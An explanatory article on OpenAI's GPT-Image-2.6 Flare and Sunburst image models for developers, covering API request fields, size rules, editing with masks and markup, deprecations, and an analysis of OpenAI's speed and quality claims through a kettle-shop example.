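# GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst: OpenAI's two image models for developers

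## What Flare and Sunburst are and which models they follow

GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst are AI models that make and edit pictures from written instructions. OpenAI released both on November 4, 2026, for software developers to build into their own products. Flare is the faster model, and Sunburst is for detailed work and pictures that will be edited repeatedly.

Flare and Sunburst are the developers' part of a wider update that OpenAI calls Images 2.6. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the update for ChatGPT, for the programming tool Codex, and for the company's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. People using ChatGPT or Codex ask for a picture in plain words and get it in the same product. Developers using the API can choose between Flare and Sunburst. They can show the pictures in an app or on a website under their own name, so people may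 see a model's output without having heard of either model.

Most of the facts about the release come from OpenAI, including its headline claim that Images 2.6 generates images 50% faster than before.

### One request for a product photo

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. For example, an online shop that sells enamel kettles can use OpenAI's API to make product pictures without anyone opening ChatGPT. The shop's software sends OpenAI a message containing the name of a model (`gpt-image-2.6-flare`), a secret key that identifies the account to charge, and a prompt, which is a written description of the picture, such as "a red enamel kettle on an oak table in morning light". OpenAI's computers run the model and return the picture as a long string of characters, which the shop's software converts into an image file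 and puts on the product page.

A basic request needs only a model name and a prompt. The opening sample in *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, contains just those two, and its prompt asks for a children's book drawing of a veterinarian listening to a baby otter's heartbeat. Other settings, such as picture size and file format, are optional. The sample, like most of the guide's code, names the 2.5 version of Sunburst, so a developer who copies it unchanged gets the older model.

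The message also has to go to the right endpoint, which is an address in an API that does one job. OpenAI's *Changelog*, the dated record of changes to the API, lists two endpoints for the new models. `v1/images/generations` produces a new picture, and `v1/images/edits` changes an existing one. If the shop already had a decent photo of the kettle on a cluttered counter, its software would send that photo to the edits endpoint with an instruction to replace the counter with a plain white background.

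OpenAI charges for this work by the token, the unit in which a model processes text and images. A text token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2*, a forum post about an earlier model in the same line, lists separate rates for text and images, and for input and output. The description of the kettle is text input, the old photo, if the shop sends one, is image input, and the finished picture is image output. A request that edits a photo can therefore use image input tokens that a request for a new picture does not.

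Latency is the time between sending the request and receiving the finished image. It matters a lot when a customer is on the shop's website trying the kettle in different colors, but hardly at all when the software works through the whole catalogue overnight. OpenAI says Flare takes six seconds at best, with the quality setting, which controls visual detail, on low.

### From GPT Image 1 to 2.6

Flare and Sunburst belong to a line of models that began in 2025. OpenAI's older image models, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, were a separate family that the company removed from the API on May 12, 2026.

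The line began with an upgrade to ChatGPT's image generation that went viral in early 2025 and reportedly helped bring in millions of new users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. On April 23, 2025, OpenAI opened the same technology to developers as GPT Image 1 (`gpt-image-1` in a request). OpenAI said the model produced better pictures and followed instructions more closely. A cheaper version, `gpt-image-1-mini`, followed on October 6.

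GPT Image 1.5 came out on December 16, 2025, and its main change was in editing. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI promised precise edits that leave other details intact, and generation up to four times faster. Precise editing matters to a shop because a model that redraws the whole picture to change one detail may also alter the product. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) calls GPT Image 1.5 "an intermediate upgrade".

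The larger step was GPT Image 2, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT as Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) reports that the model works out the composition, verifies the number of objects and checks the conditions in the prompt before it starts generating. Suppose the shop asks for the kettle with exactly three cups to its left and a label that reads "1.5 liters". A model can settle the count, positions and wording in advance, and can easily get them wrong if it doesn't. In ChatGPT this planning was called Thinking mode, and heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reported that OpenAI reserved it for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

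Image Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks image models by people's votes, offers some outside evidence for the size of that step. The Next Web reported that Images 2.0 took first place in every category within twelve hours of its launch. Its score of 1,512 was 242 points above that of Google's Nano Banana 2, the largest lead in the leaderboard's history at the time. These results are for the April model, not Flare or Sunburst.

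Images 2.5 followed on September 8, 2026. OpenAI focused this time on fidelity, meaning how closely the output keeps to the material the user supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) claimed that people and objects from reference photos were more recognizable, that edits kept more closely to what the user had asked for, and that earlier changes were more likely to survive a long series of later ones. With this release, OpenAI also gave developers a choice between two models of the same generation, one for everyday use and one for precision.

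Images 2.6 came eight weeks later, whereas the earlier numbered releases were about four to nearly eight months apart. The version number suggests that OpenAI regards 2.6 as an extension of the September models.

### Where the two names come from

OpenAI introduced the names Flare and Sunburst in September with the 2.5 release. It described GPT-Image-2.5 Flare as the default choice for most applications and said it would bring the quality, editing and speed improvements of ChatGPT Images 2.5 to the API. Its suggested uses included social media content, visual search, quick prototypes and high-volume generation. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was for what OpenAI called premium visual workflows, such as finished advertising campaigns and polished product images, where customers want tighter control from one edit to the next. Sunburst was more precise but took longer to generate images.

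The names Flare and Sunburst don't indicate which model is better. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the programmer Willison (2026) inferred from OpenAI's one-line advice on release day that Sunburst was probably "the stronger option". OpenAI's later *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* also suggests this. It advises developers who are already satisfied with GPT Image 2 to try Flare and see whether it saves time at acceptable quality. It advises those with a complex job that GPT Image 2 did not do well enough to start with Sunburst. If Sunburst passes, they are to run the same prompts and images through Flare, and keep Sunburst only where they need its higher quality.

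For the kettle shop, that advice would mean using Flare for several hundred catalogue pictures and perhaps Sunburst for the front-page image. The advice is about the 2.5 models, but OpenAI describes the 2.6 pair similarly, with Sunburst for detailed visual work and Flare for fast iteration. Both generations are still in the API, so a developer has to include the version number in the request, as in `gpt-image-2.5-flare` or `gpt-image-2.6-flare`.

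### What 2.6 added

OpenAI listed four additions to the API on November 4:

- The complexity setting lets a developer choose how much planning the model applies before it renders the picture.
- Markup lets a developer send an image with marks on it that show where a change should go.
- SVG output stores a picture as shapes and curves, so that a logo, for example, can grow to the size of a poster without blurring.
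- GIF output is a short looping animation, stored as a series of frames.

Two of these additions build on earlier releases. Planning before drawing arrived with GPT Image 2, and the complexity setting now lets developers control how much planning the model does. Markup follows a ChatGPT feature, introduced in September, that lets users place comments directly on an image. It is the only addition that also works with supported 2.5 models, so developers using those models don't need to switch if markup is all they want.

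GIFs are the addition most visible to ordinary users. OpenAI presented them as a feature of Images 2.6 as a whole, with examples such as an animated brand mascot and a product shot turned into a loop.

### The older models on their way out

Some developers will move to Flare or Sunburst because OpenAI is shutting down the model they use now. OpenAI set December 1, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT Image 1.5, `gpt-image-1-mini` and `chatgpt-image-latest` (released alongside 1.5), and February 10, 2027 for GPT Image 2. After its shutdown date, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so software that still uses it can't generate images until someone changes the code. OpenAI recommends either 2.6 model as a replacement for all four.

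OpenAI now retires its image models quickly. GPT Image 1.5 was due to last just under a year, and GPT Image 2 will have been available for less than ten months, despite its record on the leaderboard. OpenAI announced the GPT Image 2 shutdown on November 10, six days after the 2.6 release. That gives developers three months, the minimum notice the company allows for image models unless a safety or compliance concern requires a faster timeline. The 2.5 models were not on the list of planned shutdowns in mid-November.

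Developers can easily change the model name in a request, but the new model can produce a different picture from the same prompt. This may be a problem for a shop that wants to keep a consistent look across its catalogue. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the pictures, latency and cost before switching.

### How many images people make

By OpenAI's own count, the total was more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 and had reached 4 billion a week by the November release.

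The November figure is a single total for ChatGPT, Codex and the API, so it doesn't show how many pictures come from developers' products and how many from people typing into ChatGPT. It also can't measure demand for Flare and Sunburst, because OpenAI published it on the day the two models came out.

The two figures suggest growth of up to a third in eight weeks, but the comparison is rough. "More than 3 billion" could be well above 3 billion, and OpenAI described the September count as images made in ChatGPT Images and with the GPT-Image models in the API, without mentioning Codex. If that count excluded Codex, part of the increase comes from counting one more product.

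## How a developer generates and edits an image

Most developers will want to set a few options besides the model name and the prompt, because the picture has to fit a particular spot on a page. If the kettle shop needs a wide picture for a product page, its software could send this to the generations endpoint:

```
{
  "model": "gpt-image-2.6-flare",
  "prompt": "A red enamel kettle on an oak table in morning light",
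  "size": "1536x1024",
  "quality": "medium",
  "background": "opaque",
  "output_format": "jpeg"
}
```

### The fields of the request

A prompt for the GPT Image models can be up to 32,000 characters long, or roughly 5,000 English words, according to *Images*, part of OpenAI's API reference from May 2026. That reference is older than Flare and Sunburst, so the limit may have changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* says that short prompts, full paragraphs and code-like structures can work equally well. For a complex picture, it suggests labeled sections for the scene, subject, details and constraints. For a shop's picture of a kettle, the constraints might be a black handle and no text.

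The `quality` field is optional. So is the `complexity` field, and both models use high complexity if the shop leaves it out.

The `background` field can be `opaque`, `transparent` or `auto`, which lets the model choose. With a transparent background, the shop can place the kettle on a page of any color. The file then has to be a PNG or WebP, because a JPEG can't store transparency. OpenAI advises developers to ask for an isolated subject in the prompt and to check that the file contains transparent pixels. Image editors usually show transparency as a gray and white checkerboard, and a model can paint that pattern onto a solid background.

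The API returns a PNG unless the developer specifies another format in `output_format`. JPEG is faster, so OpenAI recommends it where latency matters. For JPEG and WebP, the developer can also set a compression level from 0 to 100 to get a smaller file. The developer can request several images from one prompt with the optional `n` field.

### Which sizes the models accept

The `size` field takes either `auto` or a width and height in pixels. A custom size has to meet four rules, which OpenAI documented for the 2.5 models:

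- The width and height must both be multiples of 16.
- Neither side can be longer than 3,840 pixels.
- The longer side can be at most three times the shorter one.
- The total number of pixels must be between 655,360 and 8,294,400.

Suppose the shop asks for 1920x1080, the size of a full HD screen. The longer side is within the limit, the ratio is about 1.8 to 1, and the total is 2,073,600 pixels, so the size meets three of the rules. But 1,080 divided by 16 is 67.5, so the height breaks the first rule. The shop can ask for 1920x1088 instead and trim eight rows of pixels afterward.

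An 800x800 thumbnail has 640,000 pixels, slightly below the minimum, so the shop would have to generate a larger picture and shrink it. A 4K picture of 3840x2160 has exactly the maximum number of pixels, as does the largest possible square, 2880x2880.

All four rules also apply to ordinary pictures from the 2.6 models. In its current image guide, OpenAI gives the rules for Sunburst and Flare in a passage that covers both generations. OpenAI calls sizes above 2560x1440 experimental for the 2.5 models but not for the 2.6 models, which suggests that it is more confident in the new models' large pictures.

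### What comes back

The API returns the picture in base64, an encoding that writes every three bytes of a file as four ordinary characters. This makes the text about a third longer than the file. The shop's software reads the text from the `b64_json` field, decodes it, and saves the result under a name like `kettle.jpg`. If the shop asked for four pictures, the response contains a list of four.

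OpenAI's *Images* lists the time of creation and the background among the response's other fields. A `usage` field gives the number of tokens the request used. OpenAI advises developers to use this count to measure how many tokens their own prompts, sizes and quality settings consume.

A developer can use streaming to show a waiting customer partial images before the final one is finished. The developer can request up to three, but the API may send fewer if the final image is ready first.

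Sometimes the API returns an error instead of an image. If the cause is a temporary server fault or too many requests in a short time, the software should wait and try again, with longer pauses after repeated failures. Other errors, such as a safety block, require a different prompt or input image, and OpenAI tells developers not to resend those requests unchanged.

### Editing with reference images

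For an edit, the shop's software sends the prompt and at least one existing picture to the edits endpoint. It can attach the picture as a file, or send a web address or the ID of a file the shop has already uploaded to OpenAI. OpenAI added the last two options for its GPT Image models in February 2026. A file ID saves work if the shop edits the same kettle photo many times.

A request can include several pictures. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer sends separate photos of a body lotion, a bath bomb, an incense kit and a bar of soap, and asks for a gift basket containing all four, though none of the photos shows a basket. The edits endpoint can therefore create a new scene from objects in the photos, as well as change an existing scene.

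When a developer supplies several pictures, OpenAI recommends numbering each one and stating its purpose in the prompt. In OpenAI's example, image 1 is a scene with a woman and image 2 is a photo of a dog. The developer asks the model to place the dog next to the woman, in the same lighting, and to change nothing else.

In an edit prompt, the instructions about what must stay the same are often longer than the description of the change. In an example that dresses a woman in clothes from three reference photos, OpenAI asks the model to keep her face, skin tone, body shape, pose, expression and hairstyle, along with the background and camera angle. Similarly, a shop that wants its kettle shown on a gas stove should also say in the prompt that the kettle's shape, color and label must not change.

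Some earlier image models had an `input_fidelity` setting, which controlled how closely an edit kept to the details of the supplied pictures. OpenAI tells developers to leave it out of 2.6 requests, so those with older code may have to delete that line.

### How a mask works

It can be hard to describe in words which part of an image to change. If the wall behind the kettle has three electrical sockets and the shop wants to remove one, its software can send a mask. This is a second image with the same size and file format as the photo, and it has a transparent area over the socket to be removed.

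The mask needs an alpha channel, the part of an image file that records how transparent each pixel is. A plain black and white drawing of the area to edit doesn't have one, so OpenAI provides a short program that copies the drawing's shades into an alpha channel. Black areas become transparent and white areas stay solid.

A mask guides the model, but the edit may not follow the mask's edges precisely. OpenAI describes masking in these models as "entirely prompt-based", which means the model receives the mask along with extra instructions and then makes the picture. The new piece of wall could therefore extend past the edge of the transparent area or stop short of it.

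The prompt still has to describe the whole finished image, not only the change. In OpenAI's example, the photo shows a sunlit indoor lounge with a pool, the mask marks the area to change, and the prompt describes a lounge with a flamingo in the pool.

If the rest of the photo has to stay exactly the same, OpenAI advises developers to composite the edit into the original. The shop's software would cut the repaired piece of wall out of the edited picture and paste it over the socket in the original photo. The two pictures have to line up, but every pixel outside the pasted area stays unchanged.

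### What markup adds

With markup, the shop can draw on the picture instead of preparing a mask. Someone circles the socket in red, and the prompt is to remove the socket inside the red circle. Markup is easier to build into an app because customers can circle things with a finger, without knowing what an alpha channel is. The marks can also be sketches or other annotations, which can convey more than the outline of an area.

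The software sends the marks as a transparent PNG overlay in a field called `markup`. The original, unmarked photo is the first input image, and any further images serve as references.

OpenAI demonstrates this with a photo of a kitchen in which a striped vase is circled in red. In the prompt, OpenAI asks the model to make the vase solid cobalt blue, keep its shape, the dried stems in it and the rest of the kitchen, and remove the circle from the finished photo. OpenAI reports that both Flare and Sunburst recolored the vase, kept the stems and removed the circle. It shows only one result from each model, so developers can't judge from this example how often such an edit fails. OpenAI advises them to compare the rest of the picture with the original.

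The kitchen photo measures 1200x900 pixels. The shop couldn't request that size for a new picture because 900 is not a multiple of 16. The rules for custom sizes evidently don't apply to photos a developer sends in.

Masks and markup have different requirements, and a request can contain only one of them:

| | Mask | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Transparent areas where the change should go | Circles, sketches or other marks on a transparent layer |
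| File type | Same as the photo, with an alpha channel | PNG with transparent pixels |
| Width and height | Same as the photo | Same as the photo |
| Maximum file size | Under 50 MB | 50 MB |
| Maximum pixels | None given | 16,777,216 |
| Where it works | Image API and Responses API | Edits endpoint of the Image API |

The pixel limit for markup also applies to the photo underneath. A 12-megapixel phone photo is small enough, but the shop would have to shrink a 48-megapixel one first. Some phones save a picture sideways with an instruction for software to rotate it, and the marks have to match the rotated picture.

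The markup section of OpenAI's guide doesn't list the "supported" 2.5 models, so developers who want to stay on 2.5 should test their model before building a feature around markup.

### Where the 2.6 models run

The generations and edits endpoints are part of OpenAI's Image API. For conversations with several steps, OpenAI has the Responses API, where the developer picks a text model such as GPT-6.2 Astra to handle the conversation and gives it an image model as a tool. If a customer wrote "make the kettle blue" and then "now put it on a gas stove", the text model would call the image model each time.

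The 2.5 models work this way, but the 2.6 models probably don't yet. TrustList's software directory listing *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026) reports that both 2.6 models run only on the two Image API endpoints. Its companion listing, *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), adds that OpenAI's model page marks the Responses API and Batch as not supported.

The "Not supported" entry for the Responses API apparently means only that an image model can't run the conversation itself. The page for the previous Flare, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, has the same entry in its table of endpoints, yet its introduction says that developers can select the model for the image tool in the Responses API.

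OpenAI's changelog doesn't settle the matter either. Its entry for the 2.6 models lists only the two image endpoints, but the April entry for GPT Image 2 also left out the Responses API, even though OpenAI's pricing notes show that GPT Image 2 worked there as a tool.

OpenAI's image guide provides better evidence. As of December 2, four weeks after the release, it listed only the two 2.5 models as choices for the image tool and said that the four additions in 2.6 work through the Image API. The guide is not fully up to date, since its introduction also lists only the 2.5 models for the Image API, where the 2.6 models certainly run. The Image API is therefore the safer choice for 2.6, as support through the Responses API is unconfirmed.

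The evidence is clearer for Batch, a service for large jobs that can wait. OpenAI listed it for GPT Image 2 in April, with a 50% discount. It is missing from the 2.6 changelog entry, and OpenAI marked it as not supported for 2.5 Flare. Nothing in the text of the 2.5 Flare page suggests otherwise.

Without Batch, the shop has to send its catalogue jobs as ordinary requests and stay within its account's rate limit. For 2.5 Flare, OpenAI allows 5 images a minute on the lowest usage tier and 250 on the highest. At those rates, 600 kettle pictures would take at least two hours on the lowest tier and about two and a half minutes on the highest. The limits for the 2.6 models may differ.

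### Editing the same picture several times

The choice of API matters most for an app where users keep refining one picture. With a 2.5 model in the Responses API, the app can send a short instruction and the ID of the previous response. In OpenAI's example, the first request is for a picture of a cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the second is only "Now make it look realistic". The text model can find the earlier picture, choose whether to edit it or start again, and expand the instruction into a fuller prompt.

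An app that uses Flare or Sunburst through the Image API has to save each picture itself and send the latest one back to the edits endpoint with the next instruction. In OpenAI's example for 2.6, the first request turns a photo of a shampoo bottle into a billboard beside a highway at sunset. The second sends the billboard picture back with an instruction to change the scene to a winter evening with snowfall.

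This is not hard to program, but the developer has to plan for what customers will ask. If a customer writes "go back to the blue one", the app must have saved the picture of the blue kettle and must work out which picture the customer means. The developer could use a separate text model to interpret such requests and pass instructions to Flare. The developer could also stay with a 2.5 model in the Responses API, but would give up the new complexity setting, SVGs and GIFs. Markup wouldn't work there either, so the app would need masks to select part of a picture.

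OpenAI warns in its guide to the 2.5 models that repeated edits can change details the developer wanted to keep. If the first edit slightly shortens the kettle's spout, the second starts from the shorter spout, so the damage can build up. For 2.6, OpenAI recommends asking for one change at a time, repeating what must stay the same, and checking the picture after every edit. The shop could also send the original product photo as a reference each time, so the model has the correct spout to work from.

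### Known weaknesses

OpenAI still listed four weaknesses in its image guide on December 2:

- Text may be unclear or in the wrong place.
- A recurring character or brand element may look different from one picture to the next.
- Objects may not end up exactly where a structured layout needs them.
- A complex prompt may take up to two minutes.

The list covers the GPT Image models in general. OpenAI doesn't say how often each problem occurs or how much better the 2.6 models handle it. OpenAI recommends precautions for most of these problems in its 2.6 prompting guide, so it evidently doesn't consider them solved.

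For text in an image, OpenAI advises developers to put the exact words in quotation marks, spell out unusual brand names letter by letter, and read the result before using it. Errors can be hard to spot when the text looks professional. OpenAI's sample prompt for an investor slide uses invented market figures, and OpenAI warns developers to check every number, including any percentage the model adds. In an example where the models translate a diagram of a coffee machine into Spanish, it advises checking for untranslated words.

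For recurring characters, OpenAI suggests making one reference picture first. In its example, a children's book about a young forest hero in a green hooded tunic, the request for the next page includes that picture and describes the hero's tunic, face, proportions and colors again.

Exact layouts are harder to get with a prompt. If the shop needs the kettle in the same spot in every product picture, it may do better to generate the kettle on a transparent background and use ordinary software to place it on the page.

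## How the two models differ in speed, detail and planning

A developer can switch between Flare and Sunburst by changing the model name in the request. According to TrustList, OpenAI recommends Flare for interactive work, where someone tries a prompt, looks at the picture and tries again. It recommends Sunburst for detailed compositions and editing. 新浪财经 (2026), a Chinese financial news service, carried a shorter version of OpenAI's description, in which Sunburst offers higher quality and more consistency across edits.

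A designer at the kettle shop might use both models to make a winter sale banner. She could try twenty rough ideas with Flare, pick the best, and send that picture to Sunburst for finishing edits. Sunburst would make a new picture from it, so small details of Flare's version could change.

Flare can edit too. In its September prompting guide, OpenAI said both 2.5 models edit more precisely and preserve the subject better. OpenAI was less consistent about Flare's image quality. In the guide, it rated 2.5 Flare as comparable to GPT Image 2, with only 2.5 Sunburst above it, but in the launch announcement it promised "higher-quality images than GPT‑Image‑2" from 2.5 Flare as well. A business that still uses GPT Image 2 can't be sure of better pictures from Flare until it has compared the two.

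### What OpenAI discloses about the models' design

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how the two models differ internally. The best clue is in the September guide, where it called 2.5 Flare the "small model" and 2.5 Sunburst the "base model".

A small AI model usually has fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to calculate its output. Fewer parameters generally mean less arithmetic for each picture. A difference in size would explain why Flare is faster and why Sunburst does better on demanding work. But OpenAI didn't give either model's parameter count, and there are other ways to make an image model faster. The 2.6 models have the same names and similar roles, so they probably have the same relationship, but this is an inference.

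OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the September models' training and safety, describes the training data of Flare and Sunburst together. The data included public material from the internet and material from OpenAI's partners. The description does not indicate that OpenAI trained the two models on different pictures.

OpenAI also wouldn't say whether GPT Image 2 used diffusion, an autoregressive method or a mix of the two, The Next Web reported in April. A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines the whole picture over many steps, so taking fewer steps can make it faster. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Outsiders can't tell why Flare is faster without knowing which method it uses.

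The table shows what OpenAI has stated about each model. Most of the direct comparisons are from September.

| | Flare | Sunburst |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested use (2.6) | Interactive generation and editing | Detailed compositions and editing |
| Fastest time (2.6) | Six seconds at low quality | No figure found |
| OpenAI's label (2.5) | Small model | Base model |
| Picture quality (2.5) | Comparable to GPT Image 2, or higher | Higher than GPT Image 2 |
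| Generation time (2.5) | 50% lower latency than GPT Image 2 | Longer, with no figure given |

### The six-second claim

OpenAI claims that Flare can generate a picture "in as little as six seconds" at low quality. The typical time could be much longer, and OpenAI warns in its image guide that a complex prompt can take up to two minutes.

OpenAI doesn't say what picture size or complexity setting its six-second claim assumes, and both could affect the speed. A 4K picture has about eight times as many pixels as a 1024x1024 one, and the models use high complexity by default. A developer who sets quality to low and changes nothing else may therefore wait longer than six seconds.

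OpenAI's launch announcement gives the six-second latency figure for Flare, but no similar figure for Sunburst has turned up, so developers can't use OpenAI's numbers to work out how much longer Sunburst takes. TrustList wrote that OpenAI doesn't publish latency figures for either model, which is wrong for Flare, probably because TrustList relied on OpenAI's changelog and model page.

A customer who tries the kettle in ten colors would wait a minute in total at six seconds per picture. At 20 seconds per picture, the wait would be more than three minutes, and many customers would probably give up before the tenth color. The shop therefore needs to know how long slow requests take as well as fast ones.

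### What "50% faster" could mean

OpenAI also claims that Images 2.6 "generates images 50% faster than before". This could mean that speed rises by 50% or that latency falls by 50%, and the second is a much bigger improvement.

Suppose the older model took 12 seconds to make a picture, or five pictures a minute. If speed rises by 50%, the new model makes 7.5 pictures a minute, or one every 8 seconds. If latency falls by 50%, it makes one every 6 seconds, or ten a minute, which is double the old speed.

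If the shop generates 600 catalogue pictures one after another, the older model takes two hours. The new one takes 80 minutes under the first reading and an hour under the second.

OpenAI was clearer in September, when it announced that it had cut latency "by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0". Its November sentence left out the word "latency", the older model's name and the words "up to". In September, it also told developers that 2.5 Flare had 50% lower latency than GPT Image 2. It made no such claim for 2.5 Sunburst, which it described as having "longer generation times".

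News coverage can blur the difference further. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026) reported the September claim about latency as "up to 50% faster". If OpenAI used the phrase in the same loose way in November, it meant that pictures now take half the time. Taken literally, the phrase means something closer to a 50% rise in speed, and the wording alone doesn't show which one OpenAI meant.

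The comparison is probably with Images 2.5. Suppose a picture took 24 seconds with Images 2.0 and 12 seconds with Images 2.5, the full saving that OpenAI advertised in September. If "before" meant Images 2.0, a 50% cut in latency would bring the new time to 12 seconds, the same as Images 2.5, and a 50% rise in speed would bring it to 16 seconds, which is slower. OpenAI probably wouldn't advertise either result as an improvement. If "before" meant Images 2.5, the new time would be 6 seconds with the cut in latency or 8 seconds with the rise in speed.

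It is also unclear whether the claim holds for both API models. OpenAI made it about Images 2.6 as a whole, across ChatGPT, Codex and the API. An average across all three could combine a large gain for Flare with a small one for Sunburst. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that its Sunburst jobs will finish in half the current time, or even two-thirds of the current time.

Developers can check the claim on their own pictures, because both generations are still in the API. The 2.5 models don't have a complexity setting, so a fair test would time 2.6 Flare at both low and high complexity against 2.5 Flare, with the same prompt, size and quality setting. In its September guide, OpenAI warned that a speed gain on one workload doesn't establish a fixed gain on another.

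### Quality and complexity are separate settings

The quality setting controls visual detail and fidelity, such as the texture of the enamel or the sharpness of small letters on the kettle's label. The complexity setting controls planning, such as deciding where to place six cups around the kettle.

According to TrustList's summary, OpenAI's changelog describes complexity as a trade-off between detail and speed. Complexity should help with different faults than the quality setting does, although that description could fit both. Higher quality is worth trying when a diagram's label is in the right place but its letters are blurry, and higher complexity when the letters are sharp but the label points to the wrong part.

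OpenAI recommends low complexity for most edits, and medium or high for images with many elements or constraints. This makes sense because an existing photo already has a composition. If an edit only changes the color of a kitchen wall, for example, the position of the kettle is already set.

The `complexity` field defaults to high for both models, so a developer who leaves it out gets more planning than OpenAI recommends for most edits, and probably a longer wait. In an app that mainly edits photos, setting the field to `low` may be the easiest way to save time.

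OpenAI lists six quality settings for 2.5 Flare: `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh`, `max` and `auto`. Developers should check that the 2.6 models accept `xhigh` and `max` before relying on them. In September, OpenAI advised using these two only when they fix a fault that lower settings leave and the extra wait is acceptable. It also warned that a higher setting doesn't guarantee a better picture.

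OpenAI cautioned that two models on the same quality setting may differ in both picture quality and response time. For example, a medium picture from Sunburst could look better than a medium one from Flare but take longer. For a first comparison, OpenAI suggested keeping the quality setting, prompt, reference images and picture size the same. The shop could then compare Flare at high quality with Sunburst at medium, to see whether the smaller model does well enough at the higher setting.

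Even with only low, medium and high for each setting, the two models give 18 combinations. OpenAI's September guide sensibly suggests choosing the model first and then changing one setting at a time. If the pictures are good enough, the shop lowers the quality setting until they no longer are. If they aren't, it raises the quality setting before rewriting the prompt.

### Changing the background of a photo

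If the shop has a good photo of its red kettle in front of a gray wall and wants a pale yellow wall for the spring catalogue, it should start with Flare at low complexity and medium quality.

Low complexity fits because the edit makes one change and the photo already fixes the position of everything else. OpenAI used medium quality for most of its photo edits in the September guide, including one that cuts a product out of its background. The shop can try low quality next, which is the better choice if nobody can see a difference at the size on the product page.

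The prompt matters more than the settings here. It should specify that only the wall color changes and that the kettle's shape, label, position and shadow stay the same. The shop should then zoom in on the gap between the handle and the lid, where a patch of gray wall could easily remain. It should also check the shiny enamel, which reflects its surroundings. A trace of yellow in the reflection may look natural, but the kettle's red still has to match the real product.

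Sunburst is the better choice for a series of edits that build on one another, such as changing the table in a photo, then adding a cloth, then softening the light, because OpenAI's main promise for Sunburst is consistency across such edits. Flare may be enough for a shop that only needs the same photo with twelve wall colors, one for each month, because it can make each version from the original.

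### Making a dense infographic

An infographic has to be right in many places at once. Suppose the shop wants a poster that shows how it makes an enamel kettle, with eight numbered steps. It could send this request to the generations endpoint:

```
{
  "model": "gpt-image-2.6-sunburst",
  "prompt": "A clean infographic titled 'How we make your kettle'.
    Show eight numbered steps, joined in order by seven arrows:
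    1 'Cut the steel', 2 'Press the body', 3 'Weld the spout',
    4 'Clean the metal', 5 'Dip in enamel', 6 'Let it dry',
    7 'Fire in the kiln', 8 'Fit the handle'.
    One simple drawing per step. White background. No other text.",
  "size": "1024x1536",
  "quality": "high",
  "complexity": "high"
}
```

(The prompt runs over several lines here to make it easier to read. In a real request it has to be one line.)

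Sunburst is the natural first choice because OpenAI recommends it for detailed compositions. The picture needs a title, eight drawings, eight labels and seven arrows, all in the right order, so it fits OpenAI's advice on medium or high complexity. High is the default, but specifying it keeps the shop on high if OpenAI later changes the default.

In September, OpenAI recommended high quality for dense labels and diagrams. Its example was a classroom diagram of cellular respiration. In the prompt, OpenAI listed three stages and eight molecules and told the model to avoid tiny text. OpenAI used only medium quality for another diagram in the same guide, which showed the inside of a coffee machine. It named a few parts in that prompt and left most of the content to the model. The shop can therefore start with high and test whether medium keeps the labels readable.

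Someone still has to check the result against the prompt. The labels could all be correct while an arrow runs from step 5 to step 7, or the drawing for "Weld the spout" could show a kettle that already has a handle. If the poster passes, the shop can run the same request through Flare. If Flare's version also passes and arrives sooner, the shop has no reason to use Sunburst for the next poster.

### The fastest model can take longer

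Generating an image quickly saves no time if the user has to discard it. In its September guide, OpenAI advised developers to track failures and retries as well as typical and slow response times.

For example, suppose Flare takes 10 seconds to make the poster and gets it right 4 times in 10. The shop then needs an average of two and a half attempts, or 25 seconds, for each usable poster. If Sunburst takes 20 seconds but gets it right 9 times in 10, it is slightly faster on average, at about 22 seconds per usable poster, and leaves far fewer bad posters to check. With the yellow wall, Flare might also succeed 9 times in 10, and would then need about 11 seconds per usable picture, half as long as Sunburst.

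These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published success rates for such jobs. The shop can measure its own rates by sending the same request to each model many times, since one good picture from either model could be luck.

### Independent tests and rankings

No independent timing of the 2.6 models had turned up by early December 2026, so the six-second and 50% figures come only from OpenAI. TrustList also found no independent test when it listed the models. No published comparison between either model and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 has turned up.

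The closest outside evidence on speed is about the September models. On September 11, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported that the 2.5 models took the top two places in its ranking of image models and made better pictures than GPT Image 2 in less than half the time, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts* (2026). This supports OpenAI's September claim about latency, and even suggests that "up to 50%" was modest, which is some reason to take the new speed claim seriously. But the report doesn't give times in seconds, separate results for Flare and Sunburst, or the number of votes behind the ranking.

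Image Arena is the best-known ranking of picture quality, and its voters don't know which model made which picture. It belongs to Arena, a separate site from Artificial Analysis. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of Arena's rankings for November 23–29 by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the scores reflect what voters prefer and don't measure ability directly. The highlight of that week was ByteDance's image model Seedream 5.5, which entered in 11th place with 1,296 points.

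We found no Arena rank for 2.6 Flare or Sunburst. Arena lists a new model only after it has received enough votes, and the November ranking came less than four weeks after the release, so the missing rank isn't a sign of poor results.

Once Arena ranks Flare and Sunburst, the precision of their scores will depend on how many votes they have received. In Arena's ranking of text models, IT之家 reports, a new Google model with 4,255 votes had a margin of error of 10 points either way, while an older Anthropic model with 84,109 votes had a margin of 3. If Flare and Sunburst enter a few points apart, the gap may not reflect a real difference.

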